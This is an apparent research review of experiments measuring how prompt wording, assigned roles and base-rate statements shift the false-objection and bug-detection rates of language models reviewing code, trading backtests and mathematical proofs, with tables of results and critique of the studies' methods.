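The programs came from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, which together have over 700 small tasks. Jin and Chen paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task, so the correct programs serve as controls. Most of the buggy versions already existed, but Jin and Chen rebuilt some of the MBPP ones by joining a faulty opening to the rest of the correct solution. The reviewers saw the task description and one program, and could not run anything.

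The first prompt asked "Does the code meet the requirement?" and allowed only a yes or a no. The second asked for the same verdict, followed by a short explanation of it. The third gave the model the role of a senior software engineer, told it to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints, and set out three steps. Step one was the yes-or-no verdict. Step two began "If your answer was NO, explain why the code does not meet the requirement." Step three asked for corrected code, again only if the answer was no.

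Three of the reviewers were commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and two were open (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1). In the figures below, a rejection is the positive outcome, whereas Jin and Chen treat an approval as positive.

### More objections, with few bugs left to find

With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 of MBPP's buggy programs and rejected 184 of the correct ones. When it also had to give a reason, it accepted no buggy programs and rejected about 380 correct ones. When it had to give both a reason and a fix, it rejected 451, or 88%, of the correct programs.

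Asking for a reason thus produced about ten false objections for each extra bug found. Asking for a fix added about 70 more false objections when there were no bugs left to catch. If one program in ten were buggy, the same rates would give a precision of 23% with the shortest prompt and 11% with the longest.

The table shows results for all five models on MBPP. Each cell lists the figures for the verdict alone, the verdict with a reason, and the verdict with a reason and a repair, in that order. The d′ values include the log-linear correction.

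| Model | Recall (%) | False-positive rate (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3 / 100 / about 100 | 35.9 / 74.1 / 87.9 | 2.1 / 2.5 / 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 34.7 / 35.1 / 39.6 | 1.7 / 1.6 / 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.4 / 93.1 / 94.6 | 58.5 / 55.7 / 62.3 | 1.3 / 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4 / 99.6 / 98.1 | 74.7 / 91.9 / 88.2 | 1.1 / 1.2 / 0.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 94.8 / 92.9 / 95.7 | 60.9 / 47.8 / 74.3 | 1.3 / 1.5 / 1.1 |

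No model was clearly better at telling buggy programs from correct ones under the longest prompt than under the shortest. GPT-4o's d′ is the least certain because its recall was at or near 100%. Its threshold (c) changed much more, falling from about −0.7 to about −2.1.

In all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, the longest prompt produced a higher false-positive rate than the verdict-only prompt, and recall rose by less or fell. Gemini's increase in false positives may not be real, though. Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt, as the baseline for a later experiment. In that set, Gemini's false-positive rates were 25.0% on HumanEval, 30.1% on MBPP and 20.0% on QuixBugs, all slightly below its verdict-only rates. Claude's rate on HumanEval was 36% in the first set and 46% in the second, so two runs of the same prompt can differ by about as much as a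 ten-point gap between prompts. GPT-4o's rates differed by less than three points between the sets, and its increase over the verdict-only prompt is far too large for this kind of variation to explain.

The reviewers already rejected about 90% or more of MBPP's buggy programs under the shortest prompt, so no wording could have raised recall by much. Some of them had more room to improve on QuixBugs. On its 40 tasks, Mistral Small caught 60% of the buggy programs with the verdict-only prompt and 72.5% with the longest, while its false-positive rate rose from 40% to 62.5%. It caught five more bugs and raised nine more false objections, but the sample is too small to say much about sensitivity.

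### Length, justification or repair

The longer prompts differ from the shortest in several ways, any of which could have caused the extra objections. A shorter, earlier study by the same researchers is evidence against the simplest explanation, prompt length. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only correct programs. On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 48% of them with the verdict-only prompt, 78% when the prompt also asked for a reason, and 89% when it asked for a repair too.

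They then wrote two more prompts, much longer than the verdict-only one and without a repair step. The first told the model to list what the description required, mark each item as satisfied or not, and then decide. The second told it to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code did, and compare the two point by point. GPT-4o's false-positive rate on HumanEval fell to 28% with the first and 15% with the second. With each prompt, the models raised fewer false objections than with the verdict-only prompt in seven of the nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

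Length alone, then, does not make a reviewer object more. Whether the two new prompts made better reviewers is less clear. The test included no buggy programs, so the results could reflect leniency rather than better judgment. The 2026 study included buggy programs but did not test those prompts again.

In 2026, asking models for a reason had no consistent effect on their false-positive rates. It raised the rates of GPT-4o and Llama by 10 to 38 points on all three benchmarks. Gemini's rates changed by less than three points, Claude's rose on one benchmark and fell on another, and Mistral's fell on all three.

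Adding the repair step had a more consistent effect. Compared with the second prompt, which asked only for a verdict and a reason, the third and longest prompt raised the false-positive rate on every benchmark for four of the five models, by 2 to 30 points. The exception was Llama, which was already rejecting at least 87% of the correct programs. A request for a repair, which some prompts for grading proofs also contain, suggests that something needs fixing. It is the best candidate of the three, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the second prompt asked for a reason with either verdict and the third only after a "no". A fourth prompt that asked for a reason after a "no" but not for a repair would have separated the two changes.

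Both longer prompts ask for the verdict first, so a model that follows the instructions gives its verdict before writing any reasons. Jin and Chen suggest that the richer prompts elicit deeper auditing, and that their results contradict the common belief that explaining helps a model reason. Neither conclusion follows if the explanation came after the decision. In that case, the longer prompts told the model that it would have to explain its verdict or fix the code, but it had no written analysis to draw on when it chose the verdict.

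Some of the explanations look like afterthoughts. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported its verdict. GPT-4o's own answers contradicted themselves in 61 cases, and in 93% of these it rejected the program and then gave reasons why the code was correct. Gemini contradicted itself in 147 cases, and in 88% of these it approved the program and then described a fault in it.

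Order alone probably doesn't explain why the two analysis-first prompts of 2025 drew fewer false objections. In the experiments on open-ended questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judges were more inclined to a positive verdict when they gave it before their critique than after it. If that carried over to code, putting the analysis first would have produced more objections. The two prompts may have worked because they directed the model to what the description required and what the code did, rather than to faults.

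### Reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main reason. Four reasons account for 87% of them.

| Reason | Share | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Claimed that the algorithm was wrong or lacked a step, often without an input on which it would fail |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Faulted the code for breaking a rule that the description does not contain |
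| Boundary error | 13.2% | Claimed an off-by-one mistake, such as < in place of ≤, where the code was right |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | Misunderstood or overlooked part of the description |

The remaining 13% is spread over smaller classes, including runtime failures that nothing in the code pointed to, such as a crash on a missing value, and complaints about speed or style. Few of these explanations objected to style, although developers often suspect that models mistake unfamiliar style for error. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports a similar result for eight models. Misunderstood statements accounted for 19% of the wrongful rejections there, and complaints about matters other than correctness were less common.

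However, an explanation records only the reason the model gave. Moon, Hwang and colleagues, in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found that variable names, comments and formatting affect models' judgments of code even when the code's behavior stays the same. A reviewer could be influenced by such features and still cite a logic error.

The largest class, "logic error", is also the vaguest. It often means little more than that the model thought the code was wrong, so for nearly half of the false objections the sorting does not identify what misled the reviewer. The other classes point to a remedy. Jin and Chen suggest, but did not test, making the reviewer quote the requirement that the code breaks and give a concrete input on which it fails. A reviewer would not be able to quote an invented requirement, and should not be able to give a failing input for an imaginary off-by-one error.

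Some of the objections may have been reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that a description can allow several behaviors, of which the reference program implements only one. MBPP's descriptions are often a single sentence, which may partly explain why most of the models rejected more correct programs from MBPP than from HumanEval.

### Correct rejections with the wrong diagnosis

Jin and Chen compared the reviewers' explanations with the known bugs in the buggy programs that the reviewers rightly rejected under the longest prompt. The explanations described the symptom correctly 91% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. This is a weak test, since "incorrect output" fits most bugs. The explanations matched the type of bug much less often: 59% to 71% of the time for GPT-4o on the two larger benchmarks, and 44% to 52% for Llama.

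These figures probably understate how often reviewers detect bugs for the right reason, as an example from the study suggests. A function that should count the digits of a number loops "while n != 12" instead of until n reaches 0. The reviewer pointed to this condition, said the loop should continue to 0, and showed that it stops too early, but then summed up the problem as missing logic. The benchmark labels the bug as the misuse of a value, so the explanation counted as a mismatch, although a programmer who read it would know what to change.

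The models' explanations matched the actual bug most often, at 81%, when the bug was missing logic. When the bug was superfluous logic, 55% of explanations named the wrong type. The models may be better at diagnosing omissions, or they may call most faults omissions, which is also their most common complaint about correct code.

### Running the proposed repair

The repair step may add false objections, but it also lets a computer test the reviewer's claim. When a reviewer rejects a program and supplies a repair, Jin and Chen's Fix-guided Verification Filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description and its examples. Four outcomes are possible.

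1. Both versions pass and give the same outputs. The repair changed nothing that matters, so the filter overturns the objection.
2. The original passes and the repair fails. The reviewer has broken working code, and the filter overturns the objection.
3. The original fails and the repair passes. The objection stands.
4. Both versions fail. Either the extra tests demand more than the description does or the repair is wrong too. The filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and has the reviewer judge again, with the failed tests in view, up to twice. If this settles nothing, the objection stands.

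The filter cut the five models' average false-positive rate under the longest prompt from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. Recall never fell by more than 2.5 points. The filter only examines objections, so it cannot recover a bug that the reviewer missed.

Judging the filter fairly also requires comparing it with the verdict-only prompt. The table gives false-positive rates on MBPP. The figures for the longest prompt come from the filter experiment.

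| Model | Verdict only | Longest prompt | Longest prompt with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 88.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 30.1% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 61.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 90.8% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small | 60.9% | 74.1% | 43.5% |

For GPT-4o, the filter mostly undid the damage done by the longest prompt, leaving the false-positive rate slightly above the verdict-only level and recall about three points higher. The other four models ended up with false-positive rates well below their verdict-only levels.

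These gains depend heavily on the benchmark's tests, which a correct program passes by definition. A team that already has tests this good could run them without a reviewer. Most of the remaining false objections probably survived because GPT-4o's extra tests wrongly failed a correct program, perhaps by enforcing a requirement like the one the reviewer had invented. Jin and Chen note that the filter is only as strong as its tests, and that the reference tests in QuixBugs are often shallow.

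A later paper, *CIVER* (Song, Haque and colleagues, 2026), tries to do without that answer key. It trains a small network to score how well a reviewer's objection fits a piece of code. The network scores the same objection against the original code, a version with the alleged defect repaired, and a version with an unrelated edit. If the objection is sound, its score should drop after the repair but not after the unrelated edit. The unrelated edit is a control for scores that drop whenever the code changes at all, which the Fix-guided Verification Filter lacks. On matched pairs of defective and repaired code, the system picked out the defective version 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is useful for sorting objections, but it is much weaker evidence than a failing test.

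### The same question for newer models

GPT-4o, which had the largest shift among the commercial models, dates from May 2024, and the newest of the five reviewers dates from September 2025. Four of the five answer without reasoning first. This matters a lot because the verdict comes before the explanation in this experiment. A model that reasons at length before it writes "no" has already checked the code, whatever the prompt asks for afterwards.

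Models trained to reason judge code better. In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), the reasoning model Qwen3-8B was more accurate than judges with up to 70 billion parameters but no such training. Several models without it, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. But a more accurate model's threshold for objecting may still shift when a prompt mentions repairs. Liu and Gao's security reviewer objected much more readily with its reasoning mode on, with no gain in sensitivity.

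Nobody appears to have repeated the three-prompt comparison on reasoning models. The closest recent results measure only recall. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) covers 226 faulty refactorings, changes meant to restructure code without altering its behavior. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized 99.6% of them as faulty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 94.7% and GPT-5.4 93.8%.

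## Auditing trading backtests: a skeptical reviewer against a plain auditor

Jin and Chen's longest prompt differed from their shortest in several ways, so comparing the two cannot show the effect of a role on its own. *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) tested this more cleanly by giving one model the same instructions and trading strategies under four job titles, two of which suggest suspicion.

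A backtest runs a trading strategy on past market data to estimate how much money it would have made. A mistake in the method, such as letting the strategy use future prices, can make a worthless strategy look profitable, so the method needs an audit before anyone relies on the result. Language models now write many of these strategies. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) calls an instruction not to use future information a weak guardrail, because the strategy can still use future prices if the test environment supplies them.

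### Forty-eight pairs of strategies

The benchmark has 48 pairs, six for each of eight types of flaw. Each pair consists of a strategy with one planted flaw and a clean control that has the same trading idea, dates and code style but differs in one detail of method. Every strategy exists both as a prose description and as code.

- Look-ahead: the strategy uses information that did not exist at the time of the trade, such as the next day's price.
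- Survivorship: the test covers only companies that still exist and leaves out those that failed.
- Data snooping: the researcher tries many ideas on the same data and keeps the one that did best.
- Full-sample preprocessing: a step such as rescaling the data uses averages from the whole period, including the part meant for testing.
- Overlapping labels: the outcomes that a model learns from extend past the training period into the test period.
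- Unrealistic fills or costs: the test assumes prices or fees that no real trader would get.
- Regime overfit: the settings suit one kind of market, such as a long rise, and fail in others.
- P-hacked rules: the researcher tries many versions of a rule, such as when to sell at a loss, and reports the version that worked.

A program scores the answers. It records whether the reviewer objects to a clean control, whether the cited lines include the planted ones, and whether the proposed fix contains a keyword specific to that type of flaw, so generic advice earns no credit. The strictest score needs the right type of flaw, the right lines and a suitable fix, which is more than right-reason detection usually requires.

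Ulesov and colleagues wrote all the strategies from a fixed set of templates, so every flaw leaves a trace in the text, which may not be true of real flaws. As *What survives honest evaluation?* points out, an agent that keeps improving its strategies has in effect tested dozens of versions by the time anyone sees a result, and the final code need not mention any of them. A reviewer that finds every planted case of data snooping could therefore still miss most real ones.

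### Four job titles

In the role experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash reviewed the code versions of the 48 flawed and 48 clean strategies. The prompt listed the eight types of flaw and stated that clean strategies were common. Only the role in the system prompt changed. Ulesov and colleagues name the four roles but do not print the sentences that assigned them.

| Role | Flaws found | Clean strategies faulted | Flaw, lines and fix all correct | Mean stated confidence |
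|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 42 of 48 | 0.953 |
| Quantitative reviewer | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 0.952 |
| Skeptical reviewer | 48 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 0.928 |
| Risk manager | 46 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 44 of 48 | 0.911 |

The skeptic found no more flaws than the auditor and objected to five sound strategies. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 strategies were flawed, it would raise about 94 false objections and 100 correct ones. The risk manager found fewer flaws than the skeptic and objected to more sound strategies.

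A sample of 48 supports this only loosely. Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split this uneven, gives a two-sided p of about 0.056 for the skeptic's five false positives against the auditor's none. For the risk manager's six against none, p is about 0.026, which would not be significant after correcting for comparing three roles with the auditor. Together the two suspicious roles raised 11 false positives in 96 audits, against 1 in 96 for the other two roles, which gives a p of about 0.005. That figure overstates the evidence because it treats two audits of the same strategy as independent. The suspicious roles probably do raise more false objections, but how many more is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the skeptic's false-positive rate runs from 4.5% to 22.2%, and even the auditor's true rate could be as high as 7.4%.

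The experiment provides even less evidence about whether skepticism helps. The plain auditor already found every flaw, so no role could have found more. With the log-linear correction, d′ is about 4.6 for the auditor and 3.5 for the skeptic. A lower threshold for objecting could explain this drop without any loss of sensitivity, because recall was already at its maximum and extra objections could only add false positives.

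A fairer test would have used a prompt that left room for the reviewer to find more flaws. The same model missed 13 of the 48 flaws in code when the prompt did not list the types of flaw, but Ulesov and colleagues did not try the roles with that prompt. The prompt they used also told the reviewer that clean strategies were common, which works against a skeptical role. The skeptic might therefore raise more false objections without that remark.

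The skeptic did better than the auditor on one measure, getting the flaw, the lines and the fix all right on 45 strategies against the auditor's 42. The auditor cited the right lines every time, and all six of its failures were fixes that didn't match the type of flaw. A difference of three could easily be chance, and the plain-sounding quantitative reviewer also scored 45. The program that scores the fixes looks for particular words, so it may also have rejected some good fixes.

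In a much larger test, roles made almost no difference. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested its best small models with six system prompts, including a strict one and a lenient one, on marking answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Accuracy varied by at most 0.55%. These models were given the correct answers, so they had little left to decide. An auditor of backtests has no answer key and must judge how much doubt justifies an objection, so a role can affect its decisions more. Similar accuracy could also hide a rise in one kind of error offset by a fall in the other.

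### What the confidence scores show

In Ulesov and colleagues' figures, the roles that faulted more clean strategies reported lower confidence, 0.911 for the risk manager and 0.928 for the skeptic, against 0.953 for the auditor. A filter that removed the least confident answers would tend to remove the risk manager's and the skeptic's first, which is what a user would want. Ulesov and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the worse-calibrated roles state higher confidence and a filter would first discard the objections of the better-calibrated ones.

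That doesn't make the filter useful, because the averages differ by only about 0.04 and don't show whether individual false objections came with low scores. Many apparently did not. Among the 281 audits with a stated confidence above 0.85, 35% of the judgments on clean strategies were false positives.

### Listing the types of flaw

The other wordings had far larger effects than the roles. Ulesov and colleagues ran the same model with three prompts. The open prompt did not list the types of flaw, the closed prompt did, and the clean-aware prompt added that clean strategies were common.

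| Prompt | Prose: flaws found | Prose: clean faulted | Code: flaws found | Code: clean faulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 39 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Closed | 48 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Clean-aware | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

With the open prompt, the reviewer faulted nearly every piece of clean code. One of its false objections concerned a strategy that learns from forward labels, meaning the returns over the days after each date. Such labels can leak test data into training. If the training period ends on January 31, the label for that day may depend on February prices from the test period. The strategy guarded against this with one line that made the labels non-overlapping and another that removed training cases reaching into the test period and left a 21-day gap between the training and test periods. The reviewer cited these two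 lines as evidence of data leakage, with a confidence of 0.85.

The reviewer was right about the flawed version of the same strategy. The planted edit computed the next period's return and bought whenever it was positive, and the reviewer reported look-ahead, cited the correct lines and gave a confidence of 1.00. In both cases it found the part of the code where leakage might occur, but failed to work out whether the code caused the leak or prevented it. A simple rule-based checker that Ulesov and colleagues included for comparison made the same mistake on all 48 pieces of clean code, because they contain terms associated with the flaws they avoid. It found only a quarter of the real flaws.

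Listing the flaws cut false positives on code from 45 to 10 and raised the number of flaws found from 35 to 48. Changing only the reviewer's threshold for reporting a flaw could not do both. An open request leaves the reviewer to decide what counts as a flaw, and almost any backtest has something to criticize. The list instead gives it eight specific questions it can answer from the code. Unlike an instruction to be skeptical, the list gives the reviewer a reason to check a preprocessing step it might have ignored and to drop complaints that match none of the eight types.

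The gain in recall may be smaller than it looks. Ulesov and colleagues don't say whether an objection that names the wrong flaw counts towards recall. But a reviewer that faulted 45 of 48 clean strategies is unlikely to have approved 13 flawed ones, so it probably objected to most of them under another name. Nine of the 13 misses came from two types of flaw, full-sample preprocessing and regime overfit. *Agentic Trading* (2026) treats indicators that use future data as a form of look-ahead bias, and a reviewer might reasonably use that name for a preprocessing flaw. If so, the list partly taught the reviewer which names the scoring program accepts. This does not affect the fall in false positives, since a clean strategy has no flaw to misname.

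*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment, on a different task, that separated describing the errors from telling the model to look for them. The model judged step-by-step explanations of moral verdicts about images. Some explanations were sound, some lacked a necessary step, and others contained a contradiction or an invented detail. The table gives the results of three prompts on the explanations with a missing step. The d′ and c values are calculated from the published rates.

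| Prompt | Missing steps caught | Sound explanations faulted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether there is an error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Defines the three kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 | 0.02 |
| Also directs the model to check for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 |

The definitions greatly raised sensitivity without adding false positives. Telling the model to look for a missing premise led it to catch another 11% of the incomplete explanations, but also to fault another 30% of the sound ones. It also made the model worse at finding other errors, with detection falling from 98% to 82% for contradictions and from 99% to 80% for invented details.

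Detailed instructions help some models much more than others. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 177 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 978-line prompt that covered four types of error in detail. The long prompt raised the share of errors found from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7. It made almost no difference for GPT-5.5, which had found 60.5% with the one-sentence request.

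### Saying that clean work is common

On code, the remark that clean strategies are common cut the false positives from 10 of 48 to none (p ≈ 0.001), and the reviewer still found all 48 flaws. This is surprising because the remark, unlike the list of flaws, doesn't explain how to recognize a flaw, so one would expect it to change only the reviewer's threshold for reporting one.

This is possible without any gain in sensitivity if the flaws are easy to tell from sound work. In the signal-detection model, a reviewer with a d′ of 4 that objects to 21% of clean items catches nearly every flaw. If it raises its threshold to the midpoint between the two curves, it objects to about 2% of clean items and still catches about 98% of the flaws. The remark probably helped because the reviewer had been objecting far more readily than necessary. On subtler flaws, the same rise in threshold would reduce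 recall.

The remark did not work on every model. Ulesov and colleagues gave the clean-aware prompt to three more reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite faulted none of the 48 clean strategies but found only 87.5% of the flaws. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini found all the flaws, but they faulted 8 and 38 of the clean strategies, respectively. Mazaheri and Mazaheri saw similar differences when they told models reviewing mathematics that subtle errors were rare.

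Ulesov and colleagues score each reviewer by subtracting a multiple λ of its false-positive rate from its recall. GPT-4o mini scores 0.80 with λ at 0.25, but −0.58 with λ at 2. A reviewer that never objects scores 0, so at the higher weight GPT-4o mini is worse than having no reviewer. Changing the model moved the false-positive rate by 79 points, while changing the role moved it by 12.5, but the role experiment covered only the model that handled this prompt best. Each result comes from a single call per strategy, with no human auditors for comparison.

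A false claim about how common defects are can also do harm. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), an auditor reviewed the work of a chain of agents. When a neutral prompt said that a defect might or might not exist and that reporting none was correct, the auditor made no accusations in 7,996 sound cases where no agent had raised an alarm. When an earlier prompt asserted that there was a defect, the auditor accepted the false claim in 62% of such cases for one set of agents and 83% for the other. The assertion didn't help with real defects either. For the agents that ran on a GPT model, the auditor's accuracy on defective cases was 26.0% with the assertion and 38.2% with the neutral prompt. For those that ran on Claude, the assertion made no difference.

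Under the neutral prompt, permission to report nothing kept the auditor from inventing defects, but it often repeated defects that other agents had invented. When an agent in the chain had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34% of cases for the GPT agents and 63% for the Claude agents.

Exactly half of the strategies in the benchmark are clean, but "clean strategies are common" may be false for real trading research. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, examined 75 papers that tested trading methods built on language models, and found that 51% deducted no trading costs. In 51 of the papers, the test might have overlapped with the model's training data, and 50 of those did not control for this. Language models coded the papers, which all came from one curated collection. Still, telling a reviewer of such work that clean strategies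 are common would encourage it to approve tests with the flaws it should catch.

Even an accurate base rate may shift a reviewer's judgments too far. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, told models what share of a set of texts came from an AI and asked them to judge who wrote each one. Pretrained models adjusted their answers less than the stated share justified, but after being trained as assistants, most adjusted them more than it justified.

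## Grading mathematical proofs: an extreme skeptic among twelve prompts

Ulesov and colleagues planted every flaw in their backtests, so they knew which strategies were sound. Graders of a mathematical proof written in ordinary language have no list of known flaws to check against. Each claim in the proof should follow from earlier claims or known results, but the writer leaves out whatever a competent reader can supply. The grader must decide whether each omission is routine or hides a mistake.

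*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) divides the usual proof that √2 is irrational into fifteen steps. The proof contains a harmless omission. It starts by assuming that √2 = a/b, where the integers a and b have no common factor. Squaring gives 2b² = a², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. The last inference assumes without proof that an integer with an even square is even. A reviewer that demanded a justification for every claim would object here, and hardly any mathematician would agree. In a harder proof, though, the argument can fail in a case that the proof skips with a phrase such as "the other case is similar". Graders usually treat an omission as a gap, and therefore a defect, when a competent reader could not easily fill it.

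Experts disagree about where that line falls. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had two experts grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad on the usual scale from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. An earlier study they cite found that graders agree on about 90% of proofs even when they only choose between right and wrong. Some of the mistakes that a test counts against a model reviewer will therefore be differences of judgment that two experts could also have.

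### Three grading prompts

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, six models graded proofs that language models had written for Olympiad-level problems. Two were commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each run at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were smaller open models, GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. The proofs came from IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench, three collections that human experts had graded. The reviewers saw the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or marking scheme.

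ProofArena labels each proof as right or wrong. The other two collections use the 0–7 scale, and the researchers counted only a 7 as sound, so a proof that lost one point for a small omission counted as defective. When they also accepted proofs with a 6, most models' scores shifted, but the main findings held.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of sound proofs that the reviewer accepts:

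$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})\,]$$

A reviewer that rejects every proof scores 50%, however many of the proofs are flawed.

Each model graded the proofs under three prompts adapted from earlier proof-grading work. The IMOBench prompt gives minimal instructions, ProofBench7pt uses a points rubric, and GIMO requires a strict step-by-step check. Under all three, the model must give an explanation and a verdict of correct or incorrect. Averaged over the prompts and collections, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort.

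The GIMO prompt did the most harm. Under it, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs but rejected many sound ones. GPT-5.2 at high effort lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy, the largest drop of any model. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound proofs accepted, so the false-positive rate rose by about 55 points more than recall did. Since recall was close to its maximum, GPT-5.2 must have rejected more than half of the sound proofs.

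The researchers suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent inconsistency. For example, a bound that looks unsupported where it first appears may be proved a page later. This is plausible, but the GIMO prompt was both stepwise and strict, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Sun's results on research proofs, discussed below, suggest that step-by-step reading alone does not make a reviewer reject most sound work.

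### What the reviewer has to compare the proof with

The material a reviewer is given can change its severity as much as the wording of its instructions. Ospanov and colleagues had models grade the 48 solutions either with only the problem and the solution, or with a reference solution and a marking scheme that listed the points for each part of the proof. They had made the flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct ones, with each error matched to a particular deduction in the marking scheme.

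Most models graded too generously with the scheme, and most graded too harshly without it. DeepSeek V4 Flash with its reasoning mode off graded 2.1 points too high on average with the scheme and 2.5 points too low without it, a difference of more than half the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from over a point too high to about half a point too low, and neither model had been told to be lenient or severe.

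Harsher grades were not better. Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes large differences more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 even with the marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without it. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, but it included recent models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

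Nobody has written a marking scheme for new mathematics, so its reviewers work without one. The lack of a scheme made most of these models too harsh, and it affects a reviewer even before anyone tells it to be a skeptic. However, a harsh grade is not the same as an objection to sound work. A model that gives 2 points to a proof worth 5 has graded too harshly, but it has still correctly classed the proof as flawed.

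### Twelve prompts for finding errors

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, the smaller models' main weakness was passing flawed proofs. On average, the share of flawed proofs they missed was 13.3 percentage points higher than for the commercial models, while the two groups' false-positive rates were only 1.1 points apart. At first sight, an adversarial prompt should help such reviewers.

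The researchers read GPT-OSS-120B's reports on proofs it had wrongly accepted and describe two habits. Sometimes the model restated the proof's faulty inference and endorsed it, as when it repeated an invalid combination of inequalities. At other times it noticed that an argument was missing, invented one, and graded the proof as if the author had supplied it. In neither case was the model giving the proof the benefit of a doubt it still held, because it had either never doubted the inference or had resolved the doubt itself.

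To find instructions that would counter these habits, the researchers took 140 flawed and 60 sound proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini, given a correct proof and a grading rubric, described the error in each flawed proof, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. They then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write and refine a set of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B until the model identified every error with at least one of them. An objection counted only if it matched GPT-5 Mini's description, so rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason did not count.

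The search produced twelve prompts, including the IMOBench prompt, here called Standard. Five of them show the range.

| Prompt | What the reviewer has to do | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Analyze the solution and accept it only if the logic is sound and the answer correct | Missed more flawed proofs than any other prompt |
| Strict Grader | Pretend not to know much mathematics, quote the proof a few sentences at a time, and fill no gaps | Disagreed with False Lemma Verifier on 51% of the problems |
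| Extreme Skeptic | Assume that the proof is incorrect, and reject it if any step leaves any doubt | Named the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, with many false positives |
| Proof Repair | Try to repair each step, and reject the proof if it needs specific changes | Caught an incomplete case analysis that the model had filled in under Standard |
| False Lemma Verifier | Try to disprove every stated lemma with a small counterexample | Few false positives, but many missed errors |

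Six of the other seven prompts have the model look for unjustified claims, informal arguments, the first error, conclusions that do not follow, faults in the logical chain, or gaps in justification. The seventh has it grade the proof as a competition coordinator would.

Extreme Skeptic, the strictest of the twelve prompts, failed to identify the right error in 32 of the 140 flawed proofs (23%). The twelve prompts together missed only three, according to the section describing the experiment, or five, according to the introduction. The same prompts worked less well on the other two models tested. GPT-OSS-20B objected to 137 of the flawed proofs and Qwen3.5-35B to 90. About 85% of these objections matched the annotated error, so roughly 117 and 76 of them, respectively, were correct.

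The twelve prompts may fit these 140 proofs better than new ones, because the search repeatedly refined the prompts on the same proofs it used to score them. Some of their wording suggests this. Claude Code had instructions to write general prompts, yet False Lemma Verifier warns specifically about lemmas that split a tree by removing an edge, and another prompt lists exact false inferences about divisibility. Another reason for caution is that GPT-OSS-120B decided whether its own objections matched the annotations. However, the counts could also make Extreme Skeptic look somewhat worse than it was, because a proof may contain more than one error, and an objection to a genuine error that GPT-5 Mini hadn't described would count as a miss.

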